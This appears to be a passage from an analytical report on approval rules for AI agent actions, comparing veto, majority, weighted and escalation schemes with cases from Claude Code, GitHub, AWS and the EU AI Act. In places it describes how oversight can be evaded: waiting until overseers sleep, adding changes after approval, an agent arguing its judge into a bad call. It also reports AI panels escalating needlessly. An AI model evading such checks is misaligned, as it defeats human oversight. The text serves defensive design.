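Three overseers like Yan's participants would need an average of 1.57 readings for a harmful request but 2.83 for a safe one. Since most requests are safe, the company saves only about 6% of its overseers' time. But an approved action waits an average of 60 minutes instead of 36.7. Sah and Stiglitz likewise conclude that delay does the least harm when everyone evaluates at once and the most in a hierarchy. Asking in turn until somebody approves falls between the two.

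Asking overseers one at a time helps more when some checks take longer than others. Suppose the security officer can confirm in five minutes whether a tested backup exists, while the engineer needs half a day to examine the rows. If one request in ten has no backup, asking the security officer first saves the engineer half a day in every ten requests. The other nine are delayed by her five-minute check and however long she takes to respond.

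Majority rule allows a better shortcut, also used with mammograms, in which the software asks two overseers first and brings in the third only if they disagree. With the same error rates, the first two would agree on 89% of safe requests, so the panel would make the same decisions with an average of 2.1 readings instead of three. The average wait would rise from about 19 minutes to 32. For most requests, saving an overseer's attention is worth the extra delay.

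### What to do when time runs out

An organisation that sets a deadline must decide how to treat overseers who haven't answered by then. If answering times are exponential with an average of 20 minutes, each overseer meets a 46-minute deadline with probability 0.9, which gives the 73% chance that all three do. Doubling the deadline to 92 minutes raises that chance to 97%. Allowing more time is therefore the simplest way to reduce missing answers when the action can wait.

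When it can't, the default can be to block the action, treat each missing answer as an approval, or escalate the request. The table compares these defaults for three overseers who each have a veto, Yan's error rates and a 10% chance of missing the deadline. Under escalation, a fourth overseer with the same error rates decides alone if an answer is missing and nobody has refused.

| Treatment of missing answers | Harmful actions approved | Safe actions not run |
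|---|---|---|
| None are missing | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| Block | 4.8% | 39.3% |
| Count as approval | 10.0% | 15.1% |
| Escalate to a fourth overseer | 6.9% | 16.5% |

Blocking an action when an overseer doesn't respond prevents some harm, but only by stopping safe and harmful actions at random, because an absent overseer knows nothing about the request. Counting silence as approval raises false approvals by half and releases few safe actions that a full panel would have blocked.

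Approval by default is also much more dangerous than the table suggests, because overseers tend to be absent at the same time. At three in the morning they may all be asleep, and then every request passes. Anyone who had taken control of the agent would only have to wait until night. Approval by default makes sense where doing nothing is the greater danger, as with an urgent security patch that the company can reverse.

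Escalation nearly restores the results of a full panel, but about 24% of safe requests would reach the fourth overseer, who has to be available at short notice and adds her own delay. If she is slow, those requests remain stuck until she decides.

Coding agents already escalate in this way after repeated refusals. When the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. According to Anthropic, the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but the user may be a laxer reviewer than the check, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands that the check blocked. A user who has just seen three blocks may well read more carefully than those testers did.

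Anthropic limits the risk by designing the check never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. A company could do the same for its own escalations by listing the refusals that no later reviewer may overturn.

### Too much escalation

If any overseer can escalate a request on her own, escalation works like a mild veto. Suppose each of three overseers wrongly wants to escalate 10% of routine requests, independently of the others. The panel escalates 27% of routine requests if one vote is enough, and about 3% if two are required.

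In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) observed this problem in panels of AI models. They turned accident investigations, emergency records and similar sources into 600 situations, each with four differently worded requests from a supervisor or colleague. A model had to comply, refuse or escalate. They compared a model that decided alone with a panel. On the panel, three specialists looked for policy violations, hidden harm and the need for oversight, and advised a final decision-maker built on the same model.

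Across eight models, the share of cases escalated unnecessarily rose from 3.8% for the model alone to 28.3% for the panel, while accuracy fell from 59.1% to 55.5%. In one case, a security analyst asked a librarian for reports from the library's own collection. Two specialists advised complying, but the third recommended getting higher approval because the subject was security, and the final decision-maker followed the third. Mistral Small sided with a lone call for escalation 70% of the time and with a lone vote to comply 0.2% of the time.

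When Sheshanarayana and Magar replaced the final decision-maker with a majority vote on the specialists' first recommendations, unnecessary escalation fell to an average of 14.7%. But that figure leaves out cases with no usable majority, mostly ties in which the specialists gave three different answers. There were between 2 and 491 such cases in 2,400, depending on the model. If these cases count as errors, the majority vote was right about 56% of the time, hardly better than the decision-maker it replaced.

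The specialists all had instructions to look for reasons not to comply, so a panel with other roles might escalate less. The pattern also did not hold for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which never followed a lone call to escalate. All eight models were well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and the results don't measure how people behave. The rate of unnecessary escalation also leaves out failures to escalate when necessary, so a model that never escalated anything would score perfectly on it.

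If escalation required a majority, the head of support could not escalate when she alone has heard about the group booking. A company could instead let one overseer escalate if she names something that the next person can find out or decide and the panel can't. The librarian's adviser could not have met that condition.

### Measured delays in ethics review

Medical research gives some idea of how long real approvals take. A study that recruits patients in many hospitals often needs approval from many ethics boards, each of which can block it only in its own hospital or region. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* followed one such study, on traumatic brain injury. The median time to approval was 114 days, and the range was 1 to 535 days. Each hospital could start once it had its own approvals, but if every board had been able to veto the whole study, all the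 hospitals would have had to wait for the slowest board.

Extra layers of review went with longer delays. The median was 98 days where one central approval covered the whole country, and 189 where other hospitals also needed extensive local review. But the countries had different procedures, and hospitals that needed only a local board took 50 days. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* found no significant advantage for centralised approval, with a median of one month against two. In Hungary approval took more than two years, and by then the researchers could no longer recruit hospitals there.

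Typical times can hide such cases. *Ethical and coordinative challenges in setting up a national cohort study* reports that a national study of COVID-19 patients in Germany had a median wait of under two weeks, but some centres waited several months. A panel that needs every member's approval can decide only as fast as its slowest member, so the company should look at the longest waits as well as the median.

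An organisation can often shorten the wait without removing anyone's veto. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* describes a trial in US veterans' hospitals that needed approval from 48 facilities. The median approval time fell from 255 days to 94 between two phases of recruitment, which the researchers attribute mainly to hiring someone experienced with the applications. A separate research committee had taken most of the time, while the ethics boards needed only two to four weeks. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other things may have changed too.

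One body can also accept another's approval. In a mostly Australian sample of 150 site openings, *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals for clinical trials* found a median wait of 48 days, but no wait for two sites that used this arrangement. Across the whole sample, however, mutual acceptance was no longer linked to faster approval once the analysis accounted for other factors. Mutual acceptance also removes the second judgment, so it suits cases where the second reviewer would have checked the same things.

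### Going around the panel

Ethics boards can stop researchers from recruiting patients, whereas the user of an agent can often switch off the approval step. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much.

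One plausible reason users skip permission prompts is that the prompts are burdensome. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. But Anthropic's figures don't show why each user skipped them, and skipping prompts is reasonable in a disposable test environment with nothing to damage.

If bypassed actions are as likely to be harmful as the rest, and a share *u* of actions bypasses the panel, its catch rate is multiplied by (1 − *u*). With Yan's error rates, giving each of three overseers a veto catches 93% of harmful actions, and a majority vote catches 64%. If a quarter of actions bypassed the vetoes, the company would still catch 70%. Majority rule would catch more if the vetoes were so slow that people bypassed them for more than about 31% of actions, while nobody bypassed the majority vote.

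A company can make approval harder to bypass by enforcing it in the database instead of in the agent's settings. Anthropic does something similar in auto mode, where the software ignores users' broadest rules. The engineer may still have the password and could delete the 40,000 rows by hand while the panel waits for its third answer. The company can measure how often this happens by comparing the database's log of deletions with the panel's record of approvals.

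## Matching the rule to the action in agent deployments

European law, code platforms and cloud services already require more than one approval for some actions. Their rules differ mainly in how they treat a refusal or a missing answer, and the booking company could borrow from any of them.

### Two confirmations under the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could exempt many of the organisations most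 likely to use such systems.

The requirement does not apply until 2 December 2027, under an amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Under Article 14(5), the organisation may act only if two reviewers confirm a match, but the article does not limit how many reviewers it may ask. If one of two reviewers refuses, the organisation could turn to a third. Suppose reviewers judged independently and, like Yan's participants, approved about 40% of what they should refuse. Two fixed reviewers would both confirm 16% of wrong matches. If the organisation could ask a third, it would get two confirmations for 36% of wrong matches, and if it could ask up to five, for 67%. A company that copies this rule should name the reviewers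 before it sees their answers.

The explanatory text in *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says the two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It also says the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically logging the separate verifications could be enough. A log can show that two people confirmed a match at different times, but not whether the second had heard the first one's opinion.

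### Approving an agent's code

Code platforms are stricter about whose approval counts. On GitHub, where programmers store code and review one another's changes, an organisation can set how many approvals a pull request needs. Programmers can't approve their own pull requests, but someone who asks Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, to write a change is not formally its author. Without a further rule, one person and an agent could satisfy a requirement meant for two people. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the requester's approval doesn't count towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve.

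This exclusion makes sense even if everyone is honest. The person who wrote the instructions is likely to read the result with the same assumptions she had when writing them, so her approval would add less than a stranger's.

A reviewer who disagrees can request changes. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that when an administrator does this, the change can't go ahead until that person approves it. But if a reviewer who requested changes is unavailable, anyone with permission to edit the code can dismiss the objection, unless the organisation has restricted who may do so. This rule combines a quota with a veto that a colleague can remove. GitHub's *Dismissing reviews on Pull Requests* explains that without dismissal, a reviewer could object, go on holiday and block a change for days after its author had fixed the problem.

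An organisation can also have GitHub cancel existing approvals whenever somebody alters the proposed change. Otherwise an agent could collect two approvals for a harmless version and then add something nobody has read. By default, though, administrators are exempt from these restrictions, so a company that lets an agent work through an administrator's account may have no approval step.

Since September 2026, the second reviewer need not be human, because GitHub administrators can let Copilot's automated review count towards the required approvals (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. In a repository that requires one approval, turning it on could mean that no human except the author has to read the change. Limiting it to documentation, for example, would save reviewers' time at little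 risk.

### Quotas in cloud services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a plain quota for a short list of sensitive operations. A team needs at least three approvers and a threshold of at least two. AWS's *Create an approval team* recommends setting the threshold below the size of the team, in effect advising against the veto rule. The operation runs automatically once enough people approve. In the example in AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, three approvals from a team of five are enough, whatever the other two think. Non-responses count as rejections, so refusing has the same effect as not responding.

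The advice makes sense given how AWS protects the team itself. Under AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, a request expires after 24 hours, and any change to the team's members or threshold needs the team's own approval. If a team of three required all three approvals and one member left the company, the other two could not approve an operation or vote to replace her. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes test requests that administrators can send to find such gaps early, though these check only whether approvers respond, not whether they read the request.

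Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager grants people temporary access to sensitive systems after a set number of approvals. By contrast, a single denial ends the request, according to Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager*. Any approver can therefore block access by denying the request before enough colleagues have approved it.

The order of answers therefore matters. If a grant needs two approvals from a group of three, the third person can't veto it once the other two have approved. In effect, the grant goes through only if the first two people to answer both approve. The table uses Yan's error rates and assumes that everyone eventually answers, in an order unrelated to their votes.

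| Rule for three approvers | Harmful requests approved | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvals, refusals have no special force (AWS) | 35.8% | 1.0% |
| Two approvals, any earlier denial ends the request (Google Cloud) | 16.3% | 11.5% |
| All three must approve | 6.6% | 16.7% |

Two administrators could both describe their rule as "two out of three", yet one would approve more than twice as many harmful requests as the other. Google Cloud also allows two levels of approval in sequence, with up to five required approvals at each. Its *Privileged Access Manager overview* lists AI agents among the possible approvers, so a company that wants two human opinions has to specify that the approvers are people.

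### A quota, vetoes and escalation in one rule

The May 2026 paper *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* combines most of these elements. An action fails if a veto holder or at least *r* evaluators reject it. Otherwise, it is released if it receives *k* approvals and escalated if it doesn't.

Setting *r* = 1 gives everyone a veto. With no veto holders and *r* = *n* − *k* + 1, the rule becomes an ordinary quota if everybody votes. Escalation after a full vote requires both approvals and rejections to fall short of their thresholds, which is possible only if *k* + *r* is at least *n* + 2. Three overseers with *k* = 2 and *r* = 2 will therefore never escalate a disagreement after a full vote.

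With *k* = 3 and *r* = 2, it will. Suppose the security officer has a veto over the deletion of the 40,000 rows. If all three overseers approve, the deletion runs. If she refuses, or both her colleagues do, it is blocked. If only the engineer or only the head of support refuses, a fourth overseer decides. If all four have Yan's error rates, this procedure approves 14.5% of harmful requests and blocks 6.8% of safe ones. Both rates fall between those of majority rule and the veto rule. About one safe request in ten reaches the fourth overseer.

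In the prototype, seven evaluators of five kinds judged changes to cloud infrastructure. Six were automated, and the seventh passed cases to a human. A low-risk change needed three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk change needed four from at least three kinds. Requiring different kinds helps guard against shared mistakes, but according to the paper, evaluators that share a data source or blind spot give less protection than the same number of independent ones.

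The prototype blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe requests in a simulated workload, while a simpler check of written policy let 336 through. This shows that the software enforced its rule, but the researchers chose the kinds of failure in advance. Because the results combine blocks with escalations, they don't show how much work would have reached a person or how many of the 7,600 acceptable requests the system held up.

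The prototype's limits on what the agent can do after approval are more transferable. It issues a temporary permission for one action on one resource, typically valid for five minutes if the action is destructive. It refused all 300 attempts to use a permission for something else or after the permission had expired. If the three overseers approve deleting 40,000 listed rows, the agent should receive permission to delete only those rows and have to ask again if it finds another thousand to delete.

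### Three kinds of action at one company

The best rule depends on the action. Suppose the booking company divides its agent's requests into three classes. The first is reversible edits, such as code changes that the company can undo in seconds. The second is production changes, which affect the live system. The company can recover from these using backups, but recovery is slow and costly. The third is irreversible outside actions, such as emailing customers and paying refunds.

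All the figures below are assumptions. For reversible edits, most overseers resemble the composite overseers who click through technical prompts. For outside actions, which are easier to describe in plain language, most resemble Yan's participants. Production changes fall between the two. In each class, one overseer is a specialist who approves half as many harmful actions as her colleagues. The specialist is the engineer for reversible edits and production changes, and the head of support for outside actions.

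| Assumption | Reversible edits | Production changes | Outside actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each overseer approves safe actions | 97% | 95% | 94% |
| Two ordinary overseers approve harmful ones | 86% | 60% | 40% |
| The specialist approves harmful ones | 43% | 30% | 20% |
| Average time to answer | 10 min | 20 min | 60 min |
| Loss per hour of delay, as a share of a safe action's value | 10% | 10% | 2% |
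| Harm from one bad action, relative to the value of a safe one | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |

In each class, one request in a hundred is harmful. The software sends each request to all three overseers at once, and all of them eventually answer. Under the weighted rule, the specialist's vote counts as two and the others' votes count as one each, and an action needs a total of three to be approved. Under majority with veto power, an overseer who refuses an action either vetoes it or votes against it without a veto. She vetoes half of the harmful actions she refuses and a fifth of the safe ones.

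In each pair of percentages in the next table, the first assumes that the overseers judge independently. The second assumes a 30% chance that all three share one judgment, perhaps because they all rely on the agent's summary. A shared judgment is only as reliable as an ordinary overseer's, so the specialist loses her advantage in those cases. The wait is the average when all three approve, and it is the same under both assumptions.

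| Action and rule | Harmful approved | Safe refused | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits: veto rule | 31.8% / 48.1% | 8.7% / 7.0% | 18 min |
| Edits: majority | 84.3% / 84.8% | 0.3% / 1.1% | 8 min |
| Edits: majority with veto power | 58.1% / 66.4% | 2.0% / 2.3% | 18 min |
| Edits: weighted | 42.2% / 55.3% | 3.1% / 3.1% | 12 min |
| Production: veto rule | 10.8% / 25.6% | 14.3% / 11.5% | 37 min |
| Production: majority | 50.4% / 53.3% | 0.7% / 2.0% | 17 min |
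| Production: majority with veto power | 30.6% / 39.4% | 3.4% / 3.9% | 37 min |
| Production: weighted | 25.2% / 35.6% | 5.2% / 5.2% | 23 min |
| Outside: veto rule | 3.2% / 14.2% | 16.9% / 13.7% | 110 min |
| Outside: majority | 25.6% / 29.9% | 1.0% / 2.5% | 50 min |
| Outside: majority with veto power | 14.4% / 22.1% | 4.2% / 4.8% | 110 min |
| Outside: weighted | 12.8% / 21.0% | 6.3% / 6.2% | 70 min |

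A majority rule with veto power takes as long as the veto rule, because the third overseer might still veto the action after two colleagues have approved it. Google Cloud's procedure avoids this wait by not counting late vetoes.

We can compare the rules by adding up each one's losses per 100 requests from harm, refused safe actions and delay. One unit is the value of one safe action in that class, so each refused safe action is a loss of one unit. The totals leave out the overseers' working time.

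| Choice | Edits | Production | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything unreviewed | 5.0 / 5.0 | 50 / 50 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Majority | 5.8 / 6.7 | 28.6 / 31.3 | 259 / 303 |
| Majority with veto power | 7.8 / 8.5 | 24.5 / 29.4 | 152 / 229 |
| Weighted | 7.0 / 7.7 | 21.4 / 26.6 | 136 / 218 |
| Veto rule | 13.0 / 12.2 | 24.7 / 29.5 | 52 / 159 |
| Refuse everything | 99 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 99 / 99 |

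For reversible edits, every voting rule does worse than having no approval step, even before counting the cost of paying people to read the requests. For production changes, the weighted rule is best whether the overseers judge independently or have a 30% chance of sharing a common judgment. For outside actions, the veto rule is best if the overseers judge independently. With a 30% chance of a common judgment, it loses more than refusing every action would, so the company should have people send the emails and pay the refunds themselves.

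### Where the ranking changes

The harm ratios are the least certain assumptions, so the next table shows the ratios at which the best choice would change. The first number in each cell is for independent overseers, and the second is for overseers with a 30% chance of a common judgment.

| The best choice changes | Edits | Production | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| from no review to some review | 8.5 / 11 | 7 / 10 | 3.6 / 5.9 |
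| from the weighted rule to the veto rule | 63 / 67 | 73 / 79 | 118 / 124 |
| from the veto rule to refusing everything | 275 / 186 | 738 / 322 | 2,475 / 578 |

Shared judgments among overseers hardly affect which voting rule is best, but they greatly affect the point at which no panel should decide, especially for outside actions, where that point falls by three-quarters. A company that has never measured whether its overseers make the same mistakes can probably still choose the right rule for production changes, but it has much less reason to trust unanimous approval of an action it can't undo.

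With independent overseers, majority rule is best for production changes only at ratios between about 7 and 21. Two other assumptions matter more than whether the overseers are independent. If the supposed specialist is no better than her colleagues, the veto rule becomes the best choice for production changes, with a loss of 30 units against 34 for the weighted rule. If overseers vetoed more than about two-thirds of the harmful changes they refused, rather than the assumed half, majority with veto power would beat the weighted rule. Nobody has measured how overseers of AI agents divide their refusals between dissents and vetoes.

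### Choosing which requests reach people

These totals are for a fixed stream of requests, but the company can also choose which requests its overseers see. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes two Anthropic customers who use a division much like the three classes. An engineer at Gusto lets the automated check handle most work but reviews each step himself when the agent touches production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, does not let the check approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, though they describe customers limiting its use.

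Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that first sorts actions by type. Actions that can't modify anything run without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because version control can reverse them. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a language model that judges in two stages. The first stage is quick and errs on the side of blocking. It flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage reviews the flagged actions again, which reduces the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

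A company can place people after either stage, and the two placements have opposite effects on the best voting rule. Suppose both stages run first and block what they flag, and the filter's misses are unrelated to the overseers' misses. For production changes, the loss per 100 requests is 8.9 units with the filter alone and 21.4 with the best panel and no filter. Few harmful requests remain after the filter, so a majority vote on the rest would reduce the loss only to 8.1, and the weighted rule would raise it to 11.3.

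If the company uses only the first stage and sends the panel whatever that stage flags, the overseers see about nine requests in every hundred, and one in ten of those is harmful. The veto rule then has the lowest total loss, at 10 units against 16 for the weighted rule. The panel also does about 28 readings per 100 requests instead of 300, so the overseers could take ten times as long over each.

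These filter figures are rough because Anthropic measured the missed dangers on only 52 real cases and tuned the first stage on the same cases. The two designs' results are therefore too close to tell which is better, but both do much better than showing people everything.

Most of the dangerous actions that the second stage missed, among those Anthropic examined, involved a mistake about consent. For example, the model recognised that a command would overwrite shared history but wrongly took "clean up the PR" as permission for it. The person who gave the instruction knows best what she asked for and can settle that question in seconds. She may be a poor independent judge of whether a change is safe, as GitHub's exclusion implies, so an approval process could ask her whether she authorised the action and ask her colleagues whether it is safe.

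Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the model that judges its actions, so the agent can't argue that model into a bad decision. In tests, showing the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the judging model worse at recognising overeager actions. Hiding the explanation from human overseers until they have voted would remove one likely reason for them to reach the same judgment.

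Companies can also loosen these filters without much thought. GitHub's automated workflows, which test and deploy code, can have access to passwords and other secrets, so by default they don't run on Copilot's changes until a human approves. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that removes this step, because waiting slowed testing. This is reasonable for a project whose workflows hold no secrets, but if the workflows can deploy to the live system, the setting allows changes to reach production without review.

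### Approving an action by its observed effects

Automated filters, like human overseers, often evaluate a command without information about its effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a routine command for rebuilding a program. The command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another.

The Caper system runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, executes the command there and records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason for the refusal. A decision typically takes about three seconds.

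To test it, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary request triggered hidden damage. They paired each task with a safe version in which the same request and command ran a harmless tool.

| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no effects report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Same model, predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Same model, observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

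Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the uncertain model also kept blocking most of the safe commands. A rival system that judges text blocked 8.8% of both the dangerous and the safe commands, so its sensitivity (*d*′) was zero. Caper blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and 1.0% of the safe ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 3.3, compared with 1.8 for Yan's participants.

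The approver in these tests was a language model, so they don't show how well people would use an effects report. When a weaker model was given the report, it blocked 4.9% of safe twins instead of 53.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Human overseers might also stop thinking about an action once they see a clean report. The tests included no attacker who tried to fool the system, for example with a program that behaves well until it has left the test environment.

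The company could let the agent delete the 40,000 rows from a copy of the database and show the overseers what disappeared. All three would learn far more from a list of 40 upcoming arrivals with separate payments than from the phrase "confirmed duplicates". Because they would all be relying on the same evidence, somebody has to check that the copy is complete and current.

The method works least well for outside actions, because restoring a snapshot can't recall an email. Wu and colleagues cut off the network during the trial run and suggest sending outgoing traffic to a stand-in that records it and returns a placeholder reply. The head of support could then read the exact message and the recipient list, but the trial run wouldn't show how 5,000 guests would react to the message.

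### Better judgment or a better rule

All this supports the view that helping each overseer judge well is worth more than spending much effort on voting rules. Under the assumed figures for production changes, replacing majority rule, the worst of the four rules, with the weighted rule, the best, reduces the loss from 28.6 to 21.4 units when overseers judge independently. Keeping majority rule but giving overseers better evidence would reduce the loss to 11.1 units if that evidence halved every overseer's false approvals.

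The improvement also changes which rule is best. With half as many false approvals, majority rule beats the weighted rule (12.7), majority with veto power (13.4) and the veto rule (20.0), because the strict rules now refuse too many good changes to justify their extra caution. A company that gives its overseers better tools but keeps its old quota would lose part of the benefit.

For irreversible outside actions, the company should first give its three overseers separate sources of information about these actions, and then improve each source. With a 30% chance of a common judgment, halving the false approvals reduces the veto rule's loss from 159 to about 80, which is enough to make the panel better than refusing everything. Removing the common judgments without improving the overseers would reduce the loss from 159 to 52.

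An overseer's accuracy also doesn't protect against bad faith, or against someone who has stolen the overseer's account. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists operations where this is the main concern, such as importing the certificates that a company's payment keys depend on, which no one should be able to do alone. If the booking company's agent can pay refunds, a dishonest overseer with sole authority could approve payments to himself. The company should require a second approval for refunds even if the overseer has never misjudged a request.
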